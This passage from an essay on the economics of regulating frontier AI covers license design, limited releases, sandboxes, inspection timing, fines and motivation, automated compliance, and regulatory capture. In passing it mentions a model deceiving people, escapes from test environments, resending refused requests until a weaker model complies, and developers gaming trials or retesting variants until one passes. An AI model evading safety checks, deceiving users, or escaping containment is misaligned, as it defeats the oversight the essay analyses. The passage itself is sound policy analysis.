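No license can admit the mixture and exclude both models. The mixture's expected earnings from any license are the average of what A and B would earn from it. If neither A nor B can expect to recover the entry fee, neither can the mixture. The regulator must therefore either let in a model that fails the requirement or keep out the mixture, which meets it.

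The mixture blocks 85% of each kind of request, but allowing it could still be harmful because a criminal could resend a refused request until it reached the weaker model. A test that sends each request once would miss this.

A regulator can get around the problem in two ways, and both change the requirement. It can treat every mixture of failing models as a failure. In the example, this means the two blocking rates must average more than 90%, which would exclude an ordinary model that blocks 85% of both kinds of request. Or it can set a threshold for a single average, which always satisfies the theorem. But if the average only has to exceed 80%, Model A passes with 85% even though it lets through 30% of cyber requests.

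Singh, Rodemann and colleagues also tried the licenses on two bird-image classifiers. One relied heavily on the background, which the requirement prohibited, and the other relied on it less. With an entry fee of 15 and a cap of 250, the second classifier's license grew to the cap, while the first never recovered its fee. This shows that the arithmetic works on real predictions, but the researchers built both classifiers themselves, and neither was built to game the test.

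The theorem limits what a regulator can achieve through voluntary bets, but inspectors could still examine Models A and B separately. Any serious standard for frontier AI would cover several dangers, so a regulator should expect a license system to admit some unsafe models or exclude some safe ones.

### When the developer is honestly wrong

Licenses deter a developer that knows its AI system is dangerous, but not one that wrongly thinks its system is safe. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) builds its model around this possibility. In the model, nobody knows how harmful a new AI system will be, and the developer may be more optimistic than the regulator, who can't observe how optimistic the developer is.

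The model has two periods. In the first, the developer releases the system to everyone or only to a limited group. Use of the system may harm the whole population, and the harm grows with the number of users. The developer bears little or none of it. A larger release is more likely to produce information about the harm, and a large enough release is certain to. Everyone sees that information, and in the second period the developer can expand the release or withdraw the system.

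This example uses simple numbers that are not from the paper. A full release is worth $100 million per period, all of which the developer collects from users. If the system is dangerous, a full release also does $1 billion of harm per period. The regulator puts the chance of danger at 20%, and the developer puts it at 5%. A first release to a share *s* of users produces *s* times the benefit and harm of a full release, and reveals whether the system is dangerous with probability √s.

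On the regulator's beliefs, a full release loses an average of $100 million in the first period, because the expected harm is $200 million. But there is an 80% chance that the system is safe and worth $100 million in the second period, so information is valuable. If a trial reveals nothing, the regulator should keep the system off the market. The best trial therefore maximizes

80√s − 100s

and includes 16% of users.

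| Rule | Share of users in the first period | Expected net benefit, on the regulator's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | −$200 million |
| The developer pays for harm after it happens | 100% | −$20 million |
| The developer pays for the harm that the regulator expects | 23% | $15.4 million |
| Limited release, then approval if the results are good | 16% | $16 million |

Charging for realized harm would work perfectly if the two sides had the same beliefs. But the developer decides based on what it expects to pay. If it sees a 5% chance of danger, it expects to pay $50 million in the first period and earn $100 million, so it releases the system to everyone. A developer that saw no danger would ignore even an enormous penalty.

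The regulator could instead charge in advance for the harm it expects, which would be $200 million for a full release. This stops the immediate full release. But the developer thinks a trial has a 95% chance of bringing good news, so it values the trial more than the regulator does and runs one that is too large. To correct this, the regulator would have to add a surcharge for optimistic developers. If it asked developers for their beliefs, they would all claim to be as worried as the regulator to avoid the surcharge.

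A limit on the first release avoids the problem. The developer wants a larger trial than the regulator does, so it uses the full 16%, whatever its exact beliefs. In the second period, the regulator approves the system if the results are good enough and otherwise orders its withdrawal. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that this policy reaches the social optimum in their model, and that a tax at a fixed rate per user generally does not.

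In the example, the limit is only slightly better than charging for expected harm. The large improvement comes from acting before release instead of billing the developer afterwards. Guerreiro and colleagues note that a tax could have exactly the same effect as the limit if it confiscated the developer's revenue whenever the release was the wrong size. The choice between a tax and a limit may therefore matter less than the paper's main result implies.

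The optimum also depends on whose beliefs are right, because the model calculates public welfare using the regulator's beliefs. If the developer's 5% estimate were correct, an immediate full release would be worth $145 million over the two periods, and the limited release only $46 million. A regulator that greatly overestimates the risk can therefore do a lot of damage with this power.

Guerreiro and colleagues have changed their conclusions between versions of their work. In an earlier version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that regulatory approval or compulsory testing was not enough to reach the optimum, and favored testing combined with liability. In a later revision, they found that testing combined with approval did not guarantee an efficient result. The newest result is therefore best read as showing what this policy can do under particular assumptions.

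### Why gamed tests lie outside the model

The most important of those assumptions concern honesty. The model assumes that the results of the first release are public and that the developer can't hide a bad result, tune the system for the trial or choose unusually careful users. Guerreiro and colleagues describe the developer's optimism as "honest disagreement under uncertainty". Their policy deals with a developer that is wrong about the danger, not one that produces misleading evidence.

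The example shows how much this matters. A full release of a dangerous system does $900 million more harm than good. Suppose the developer can make a bad trial result look good some fraction *q* of the time, and the regulator doesn't know this. The trial reveals the truth 40% of the time and the system is dangerous 20% of the time, so the expected benefit of the policy becomes

16 − (0.4 × 0.2 × 900)q = 16 − 72q

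in millions of dollars. If the developer can hide 22% of bad results, the policy is worth nothing. A regulator that knew about the deception could run a smaller trial and keep some of the benefit, but it would need to know how common the deception was.

A limited release is also useful only if the developer can reverse it. Otherwise, Guerreiro and colleagues find that the regulator should approve systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm and forbid the rest. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall them, so the two-stage policy suits models that run on the developer's own computers. Even then, a small group of users may be enough to cause a catastrophe, and a trial without accidents reveals little about the risk of rare ones.

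Developers already restrict some releases voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which released Claude Mythos to a limited group in April 2026, as an example of the behavior they model. The project shows that limited release is practical for frontier AI. But in a voluntary release, the company decides who gets access, what to report and when to expand access, and their theoretical model gives reasons to expect an optimistic developer to expand too soon.

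Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation depended partly on who knows more about the risk and whether the company can pay for the harm. Guerreiro and colleagues add another factor, how closely the developer and the regulator agree about the danger. Liability works better when the two mostly agree, and testing and approval work better when they strongly disagree.

### Sandboxes when the developer learns in private

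A *regulatory sandbox* lets a company try a product on a limited scale, under supervision, before the usual rules apply in full. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced sandboxes for financial products in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted them. Article 57 of the EU's AI Act requires member states to set them up for AI.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, study a harder case than Guerreiro and colleagues do. In their model, research is irreversible, and the developer learns about the danger privately as its research advances. The regulator doesn't know what the developer might learn, how quickly, or whether it can learn anything. They look for the rule that gives the regulator the best result under the worst possible pattern of learning.

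The answer is a fixed fee plus a hard limit on how far development may go. Below the limit, the developer pays no extra tax for further research. This works because the developer always wants to go at least as far as the regulator would. If the developer decides to stop because of private bad news, the regulator would want to stop too, so the rule should not distort that decision. At the limit, the developer must stop whatever it believes.

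The limit protects the public from what Koh and Sanguanmoo call *weak optimism*, where the developer is confident enough to continue but the regulator, with the same information, would stop. Suppose a further stage of research is worth $100 million but would do $1 billion of harm if the technology is dangerous. The regulator would stop if the chance of danger exceeded 10%. A developer that bears a quarter of the harm would continue until the chance reached 40%. Several months without an accident might lower both sides' estimate of that chance from 20% to 15%. The developer would then be more confident about continuing, but the regulator would still want it to stop.

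Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the public's losses can grow without bound even under a tax that rises steadily with the amount of research. In the worst case, the absence of bad news keeps the developer just willing to continue. This pattern is plausible for technologies whose harms are sudden and extreme, because each month without harm looks like evidence of safety.

Koh and Sanguanmoo find that if the regulator is also learning, it should raise or lower the limit as its own beliefs change, not in response to the developer's confidence. In practice, the regulator would need its own tests, its own experts or access to raw results, since a developer's reassuring report would be a poor reason to expand the sandbox. The rule is meant only to avoid suppressing the developer's reasons to stop, not to draw out everything the developer knows.

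### When to set a rule and when to check it

Independent checks are expensive, so a regulator has to decide when to make them. Gillis and colleagues distinguish the stage a rule governs from the stage when someone checks compliance. For example, a rule about how a company trains or tests its model can apply before release even if the regulator checks compliance only after something goes wrong.

In their example, a lender's training data may show either that bad times are certain or that good times are likely. The regulator wants the lender to lend cautiously in the first case and freely in the second, but the lender always prefers to lend freely.

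| Rule | Regulator's payoff, where *c* is the cost of an inspection |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Ban on free lending | 2 |
| Heavy penalty for any bad outcome | 2 |
| Inspection of every model before use | 2.75 − *c* |
| Inspection only if free lending leads to a bad outcome | 2.75 − *c*/4 |

The ban stops free lending even when it would be beneficial. The heavy penalty has the same effect, because bad luck could ruin a lender that made a reasonable choice. A milder penalty would work here, but the regulator would have to set it at the right level. An inspector judges the lender's decision by what the lender knew at the time. If the regulator inspects only after a bad outcome, a lender that follows the rule is inspected a quarter of the time, and the threat of inspection is still enough to make it comply.

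Delayed inspection is attractive for frontier AI because there may never be enough skilled inspectors to examine every model before release. It depends on good records, since an inspector who arrives months later must reconstruct what the developer knew when it made its decision. It also depends on a penalty the developer fears. Gillis and colleagues conclude that the regulator should check before deployment if penalties after the event are limited.

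A regulator should not wait for a catastrophe before inspecting a developer, but it could inspect after the lesser events discussed earlier, such as escapes from a test environment. California's subpoena to OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion worked roughly this way, though the dispute over redacted messages shows how hard it can be to find out afterwards what a company knew. Inspecting after incidents also gives developers a reason to overlook them, so the regulator would need to carry out some inspections without waiting for an incident.

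## Does the principal-agent picture fit AI developers?

The models so far assume that the developer knows how to make its systems safer and weighs the cost of doing so against what it gains, and that the regulator wants whatever is best for the public. Either assumption can be wrong. Some objections to the principal-agent picture can be handled by changing the numbers in the models, while others require a different model.

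### When nobody knows how to reduce the harm

A frontier developer may not know how to stop its model from deceiving people, whereas a mechanic who cheats a customer usually knows how to repair the car. The regulator may not know how to stop the deception either. If neither knows, the developer has no method to withhold, so the regulator can't obtain one by raising the penalty, and the obvious remedy is research.

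Lack of knowledge is common in the industry. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI in companies. More than 120 of them found that even staff assigned to responsible-AI work, such as testing for unfairness or explaining a model's decisions, often lacked the expertise for it. In one study, many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without knowing what the metrics meant. The metrics' designers understood them, so this is a gap in training more than in science. The science of preventing catastrophes is probably much less developed.

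In the earlier example of care before release, spending another $30 million cut expected harm by $50 million. Now suppose the developer could spend that money in two ways, only one of which works, and nobody knows which. Picking one at random cuts expected harm by $25 million, so it isn't worth $30 million even to society. A developer that had to pay for every accident would rightly fund neither.

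Research that identified the working method would be worth $20 million to society for each developer that then used it. If the research cost $60 million, it would be worthwhile if five developers used the method but not if only one did, which is a case for public funding or a shared research fund. But research alone would achieve nothing here. A developer that bears a quarter of the harm saves only $12.5 million by using the proven method, so it wouldn't spend the $30 million without a further incentive.

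Developers can also choose to remain ignorant of a risk. *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2006) describes an experiment in which people could avoid learning how their decisions affected others. Many who would otherwise have been generous chose not to know, and then acted selfishly. Similarly, a company that never tests for a danger can truthfully say that it knew of none. This is ordinary hidden action, because research is a task the developer can neglect. Genuine ignorance needs to be modeled differently, with the parties learning over time, as they do in models where developer and regulator honestly disagree about the risk. Genuine ignorance also makes shared experience more useful. Deng and colleagues point out that AI lacks the structured incident reviews of other safety-critical industries, and recommend that even competitors share information about failures.

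### Staff who already care about safety

In the two-effort example, the developer gained 1 from each unit of real effort because accidents would harm it. Employees who want to prevent harm for its own sake might raise that figure to 1.5. This changes only a parameter of the model, and the public benefits. The harder problem is that a penalty might weaken that motive.

The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. When parents arrived after closing time, a teacher had to stay with the child. At the start of the fifth week, six randomly chosen centers introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who came at least ten minutes late. The centers removed the fine at the start of week 17.

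| Late pickups per center per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centers with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centers without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late pickups doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say they can't distinguish between them with their data. Parents may have felt guilty about imposing on a teacher's kindness, and stopped feeling guilty once they could pay for the extra time. Or they may have feared some unstated punishment, such as losing their child's place, and learned from the fine that nothing worse would happen.

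If the second explanation is right, a law with a $1 million maximum fine could reassure a developer that had feared something worse. California's lawsuit against OpenAI should have the opposite effect, because it could cost the company far more.

Other evidence is less favorable to the idea that fines backfire. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020), in *Is a fine still a price?*, tried to replicate the day-care result with an online survey and found that fines reduced how often people expected to be late, although their actual behavior may differ. Dusek, Pardo and Traxler (2020), in *Salience, Incentives, and Timely Compliance*, randomly varied the wording of 80,000 speeding tickets and found that stressing the penalties for late payment made drivers more likely to pay. Gneezy and Rustichini themselves expected that a large enough fine would deter lateness.

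Bénabou and Tirole's theory helps explain why the results differ. In their model, a person chooses an amount of good to do, *a*, to maximize

(s + my)a − C(a) + μ₁E(s | a, y) − μ₂E(m | a, y)

Here *s* is how much the person cares about the cause, *m* is how much they care about money, *y* is the reward for each unit of good, and C(a) is the cost. A penalty for doing less works like a reward for doing more. The terms with *E* represent reputation. The person wants others to believe that *s* is high and *m* is low, and μ₁ and μ₂ measure how strongly. Others can see only the person's action and the reward, so a larger reward makes a good deed look more like self-interest.

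Suppose half of all AI companies have leaders who care about safety. Without a rule, 80% of those companies pay for outside tests, compared with 10% of the rest. An engineer looking for a responsible employer would estimate an 89% chance that a company's leaders care if it pays for tests, and an 18% chance if it doesn't. A small fine for skipping tests raises the share of indifferent companies that pay from 10% to 50%. The engineer's estimates become 62% and 29%, so paying for tests improves a company's reputation less than half as much as before. Some companies whose leaders care about safety may then stop paying.

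This effect should be stronger for work that outsiders can see, such as published safety research, than for a safeguard fixed quietly. In *Doing Good or Doing Well?*, Ariely, Bracha and Meier found experimentally that money weakens people's desire to look good, and concluded that payments are more likely to backfire when good deeds are public.

In the two-effort example, a reward of 0.5 per point of score adds 0.2 units of real effort. If employees' convictions had added 0.5 to the developer's gain from each unit of real effort, the rule would reduce safety only if it destroyed more than 40% of that motive. A loss that large seems unlikely for a whole company, since managers routinely compare fines with costs. It is easier to imagine for a researcher who used to look for dangers out of conviction and now has to fill in a form about them.

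Competition is probably a bigger threat to good motives than fines are. In more than 120 of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, companies often gave responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. Staff described understaffed teams and managers who resisted any work that would delay a launch. Some said colleagues had moved to projects with more resources.

Suppose managers who care about safety would give up $20 million for another month of testing. Waiting costs them $5 million if their rival also waits, but $40 million if the rival releases first and takes their customers. They will therefore wait only if they expect the rival to wait too. A rule that makes both companies wait lets the managers do the testing they already want to do, so good motives can be a reason to regulate as well as a reason to design the regulation carefully.

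### Compliance work that builds skill

A company's first risk assessment may be poor, but the people who wrote it will know more when they write the next one. The two-effort example leaves out this learning because it covers a single period. If a year of compliance work cut the developer's cost of real effort by a quarter, the developer would choose 1.33 units of real effort the following year even with no rule, more than the 1.25 units it chose under the best rule based on the score. A rule that looks wasteful in its first year could therefore be worthwhile, but showing this would require a model that covers several years.

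Deng and colleagues found signs of this kind of learning. Before 2022, fairness testing often depended on a few enthusiasts or followed a public scandal, while studies published after 2023 describe established procedures and specialized jobs. Regulation seems to have contributed, because employees used the threat of it to persuade managers to fund their work, presenting safety as a condition of doing business in regulated markets. This worked best in companies that already had strong legal and compliance departments. Even rules not yet in force, such as the EU's AI Act, led companies to write policies and hire staff.

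The review also warns of *symbolic compliance*, in which a company creates committees and documents that satisfy a regulator but changes little else. Studies of finance, healthcare and human resources found that organizations often formally required fairness testing without giving anyone the skills or support to do it. Deng and colleagues compare this with American employers' response to antidiscrimination law, where courts treated formal procedures as evidence of diligence even when practices had not changed. They recommend requiring companies to show how they acted on the risks they found.

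The evidence that regulation gives safety staff more influence is suggestive but limited. Deng and colleagues' review cites six studies for its main statement of this finding. Of the 161 studies it covers, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two ran controlled experiments. Interviewees can report that their team got a larger budget because of a new law, but not how much harm the budget prevented. Safety staff also have reason to praise rules that make their jobs more important. One study gives stronger evidence of change over time because it interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, but it measured their attitudes rather than their companies' safety.

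Most of the studies concern older kinds of AI, such as systems that score loan applicants. Deng and colleagues call for research inside frontier developers, where speed and high stakes may produce different behavior. A bank's compliance department can stop a product because the bank has spent decades under supervision, but a team with the same name at a young AI company may have much less power.

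### Does cheap compliance mean cheap evidence?

AI itself may reduce the cost of compliance. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) argue in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* that AI agents could run safety tests, look for weaknesses in other models, monitor for incidents, file reports and answer regulators' questions. They expect AI to help less with physical security, tests that need human participants, and waiting periods. For example, automation would not shorten a legally required six-month wait before a developer could distribute a model's weights.

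Some of these tasks reduce harm, while others only produce evidence. The table uses the two-effort example again, with a reward of 2 per point of score. "Half the cost" means that each extra unit of that kind of effort raises its marginal cost by half as much as before.

| What AI changes | Real effort | Evidence effort | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.07 | 1.47 | 1.89 |
| Evidence effort at half the cost, but specialists still do it | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
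| Evidence effort at half the cost, with little need for specialists | 1.43 | 3.71 | 4.29 |
| Real effort at half the cost | 3.20 | 0.40 | 1.68 |

If AI makes evidence easier to produce but specialists still have to supervise the work, the developer produces so much evidence that real effort falls to zero. If AI also frees the specialists from almost all of this supervision (reducing the competition between the two kinds of effort by 80%), real effort rises, but the developer still puts a lot of effort into evidence. Making safety work easier gives by far the best result but the lowest score. Automation therefore changes the model's parameters, and whether this helps depends on which kind of work it makes easier.

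O'Keefe and Frazier propose *automatability triggers*, under which a rule would take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. In their illustration, a rule on exporting the weights of models that help people make pathogens would wait for an automated test that costs at most $10,000 per model and has false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1%. This would limit the burden on smaller companies. But models might gain the dangerous ability before such a test exists, as they acknowledge, and the public would be unprotected in the meantime.

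A cheap test also makes it cheaper for a developer to keep trying until a model passes. If the test missed 1% of dangerous models and its errors were independent, submitting 100 variants of a dangerous model would cost $1 million and give a 63% chance that at least one passed. The regulator could guard against this by running the test itself or recording every attempt.

O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest that companies using approved compliance tools might face fewer inspections, or that courts might presume they had complied. A company would lose this protection if it gave the tool false or incomplete information. The regulator would still have to discover the deception, so some of the savings from automation should pay for independent checks of the information developers give the tools.

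### The regulator as an agent

The regulator acts for the public, but the public sees little of its work. *The theory of economic regulation* (Stigler, 1971) argues that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly serves the industry's interests. Economists call this regulatory capture. A company with billions of dollars at stake will study a rule closely and lobby hard, while a voter who might lose a few dollars has little reason to learn about it. Stigler expected industries to seek rules that keep out competitors more often than they seek cash subsidies, because newcomers could share the subsidies. He noted that the federal agency for civil aviation had not allowed any new major airlines since it was created in 1938.

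Stigler's evidence was weaker than his claim. For example, he found that in the early 1930s American states set looser weight limits for trucks where railroads carried freight over longer distances and so competed less with trucks. He took this as a sign of the railroads' influence. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, discuss another possible explanation, that heavy trucks endangered fewer people in these states. They also note that his theory fits poorly with the deregulation of airlines and trucking soon after he published it, and with environmental rules that industry opposed. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) concludes that regulation is sometimes, but not always, worse than the problem it addresses.

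A useful safety rule can still protect large companies. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's view that large drug companies can much more easily afford to prove a drug safe and effective than small ones can, and that the 2010 American banking reforms drove out many smaller banks. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois reduce this danger by placing their heavier duties only on large developers. Stigler's theory is one possible explanation for why OpenAI asked for tougher rules.

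A regulator's interests can differ from the public's even without capture. Legislators may judge an agency by what they can see, such as how many reports it collects or how developers score. In the two-effort example, the best reward for society was 0.625 per point. An agency that wanted to show rising scores would set the reward at 3 or more, which would leave real effort lower than with no rule. An agency whose staff hoped to work for developers might set it too low. Budgets can also limit regulators. An early version of a California bill on chatbots for children would have created a standards board costing $7.5 million to $15 million a year, according to O'Keefe and Frazier. A company can spend more on one leading AI researcher than a small agency can spend on a whole team.

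If a regulator has limited money and skill, the same model still works with a lower probability that the regulator discovers a violation. Capture requires a different model, because a captured regulator no longer wants what the public wants, and giving it more power could make the public worse off. That model should not treat officials as purely selfish, though, because, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out, many may believe in their agency's mission, just as many AI researchers care about safety.

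### Several regulators at once

A frontier developer answers to state governments, the federal government and the EU, which want different things. The EU's concerns include fundamental rights, while California's SB 53 focuses on catastrophes. Federal aims have changed with the administration. In 2024, the Biden administration proposed requiring companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but in January 2025 a new executive order took a deregulatory approach.

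The EU presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, while SB 53's threshold is 10²⁶. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore face the EU's heaviest duties for general-purpose models but none of SB 53's duties for frontier models.

Economists call this arrangement *common agency*. Under it, rules that are sensible on their own can do harm in combination. Suppose three regulators each reward the compliance score in the two-effort example at 0.6 per point. One regulator alone would raise real effort to 1.24 and produce no evidence effort. Together they offer 1.8 per point, so real effort falls to 1.09, evidence effort rises to 1.25, and society's net gain drops from 2.95 to 1.21. No regulator would see its own rule as the cause. If the regulators measured different things, each might also raise its reward to draw the developer's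 staff back to its own measure.

Regulators may also rely on one another for expensive evaluations. The EU's AI Office can evaluate an AI model directly, so a state may see little need to build its own evaluation team, even if the EU never examines the danger that worries the state most. Analyzing these problems requires a principal-agent model with several principals, because treating their combined rules as the work of one regulator ignores how each regulator responds to the others.

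Having several regulators also makes capture harder, since a company would have to capture all of them. If each of three agencies had a 30% chance of capture and the chances were independent, the chance that all three would be captured would be only 2.7%. The true figure would be higher because the same companies lobby all of them. Regulators could keep much of this protection and avoid some duplicated work by accepting a common report while still running their own checks. A federal law that overrode the states' rules would remove more duplication but leave American developers with fewer regulators to persuade.
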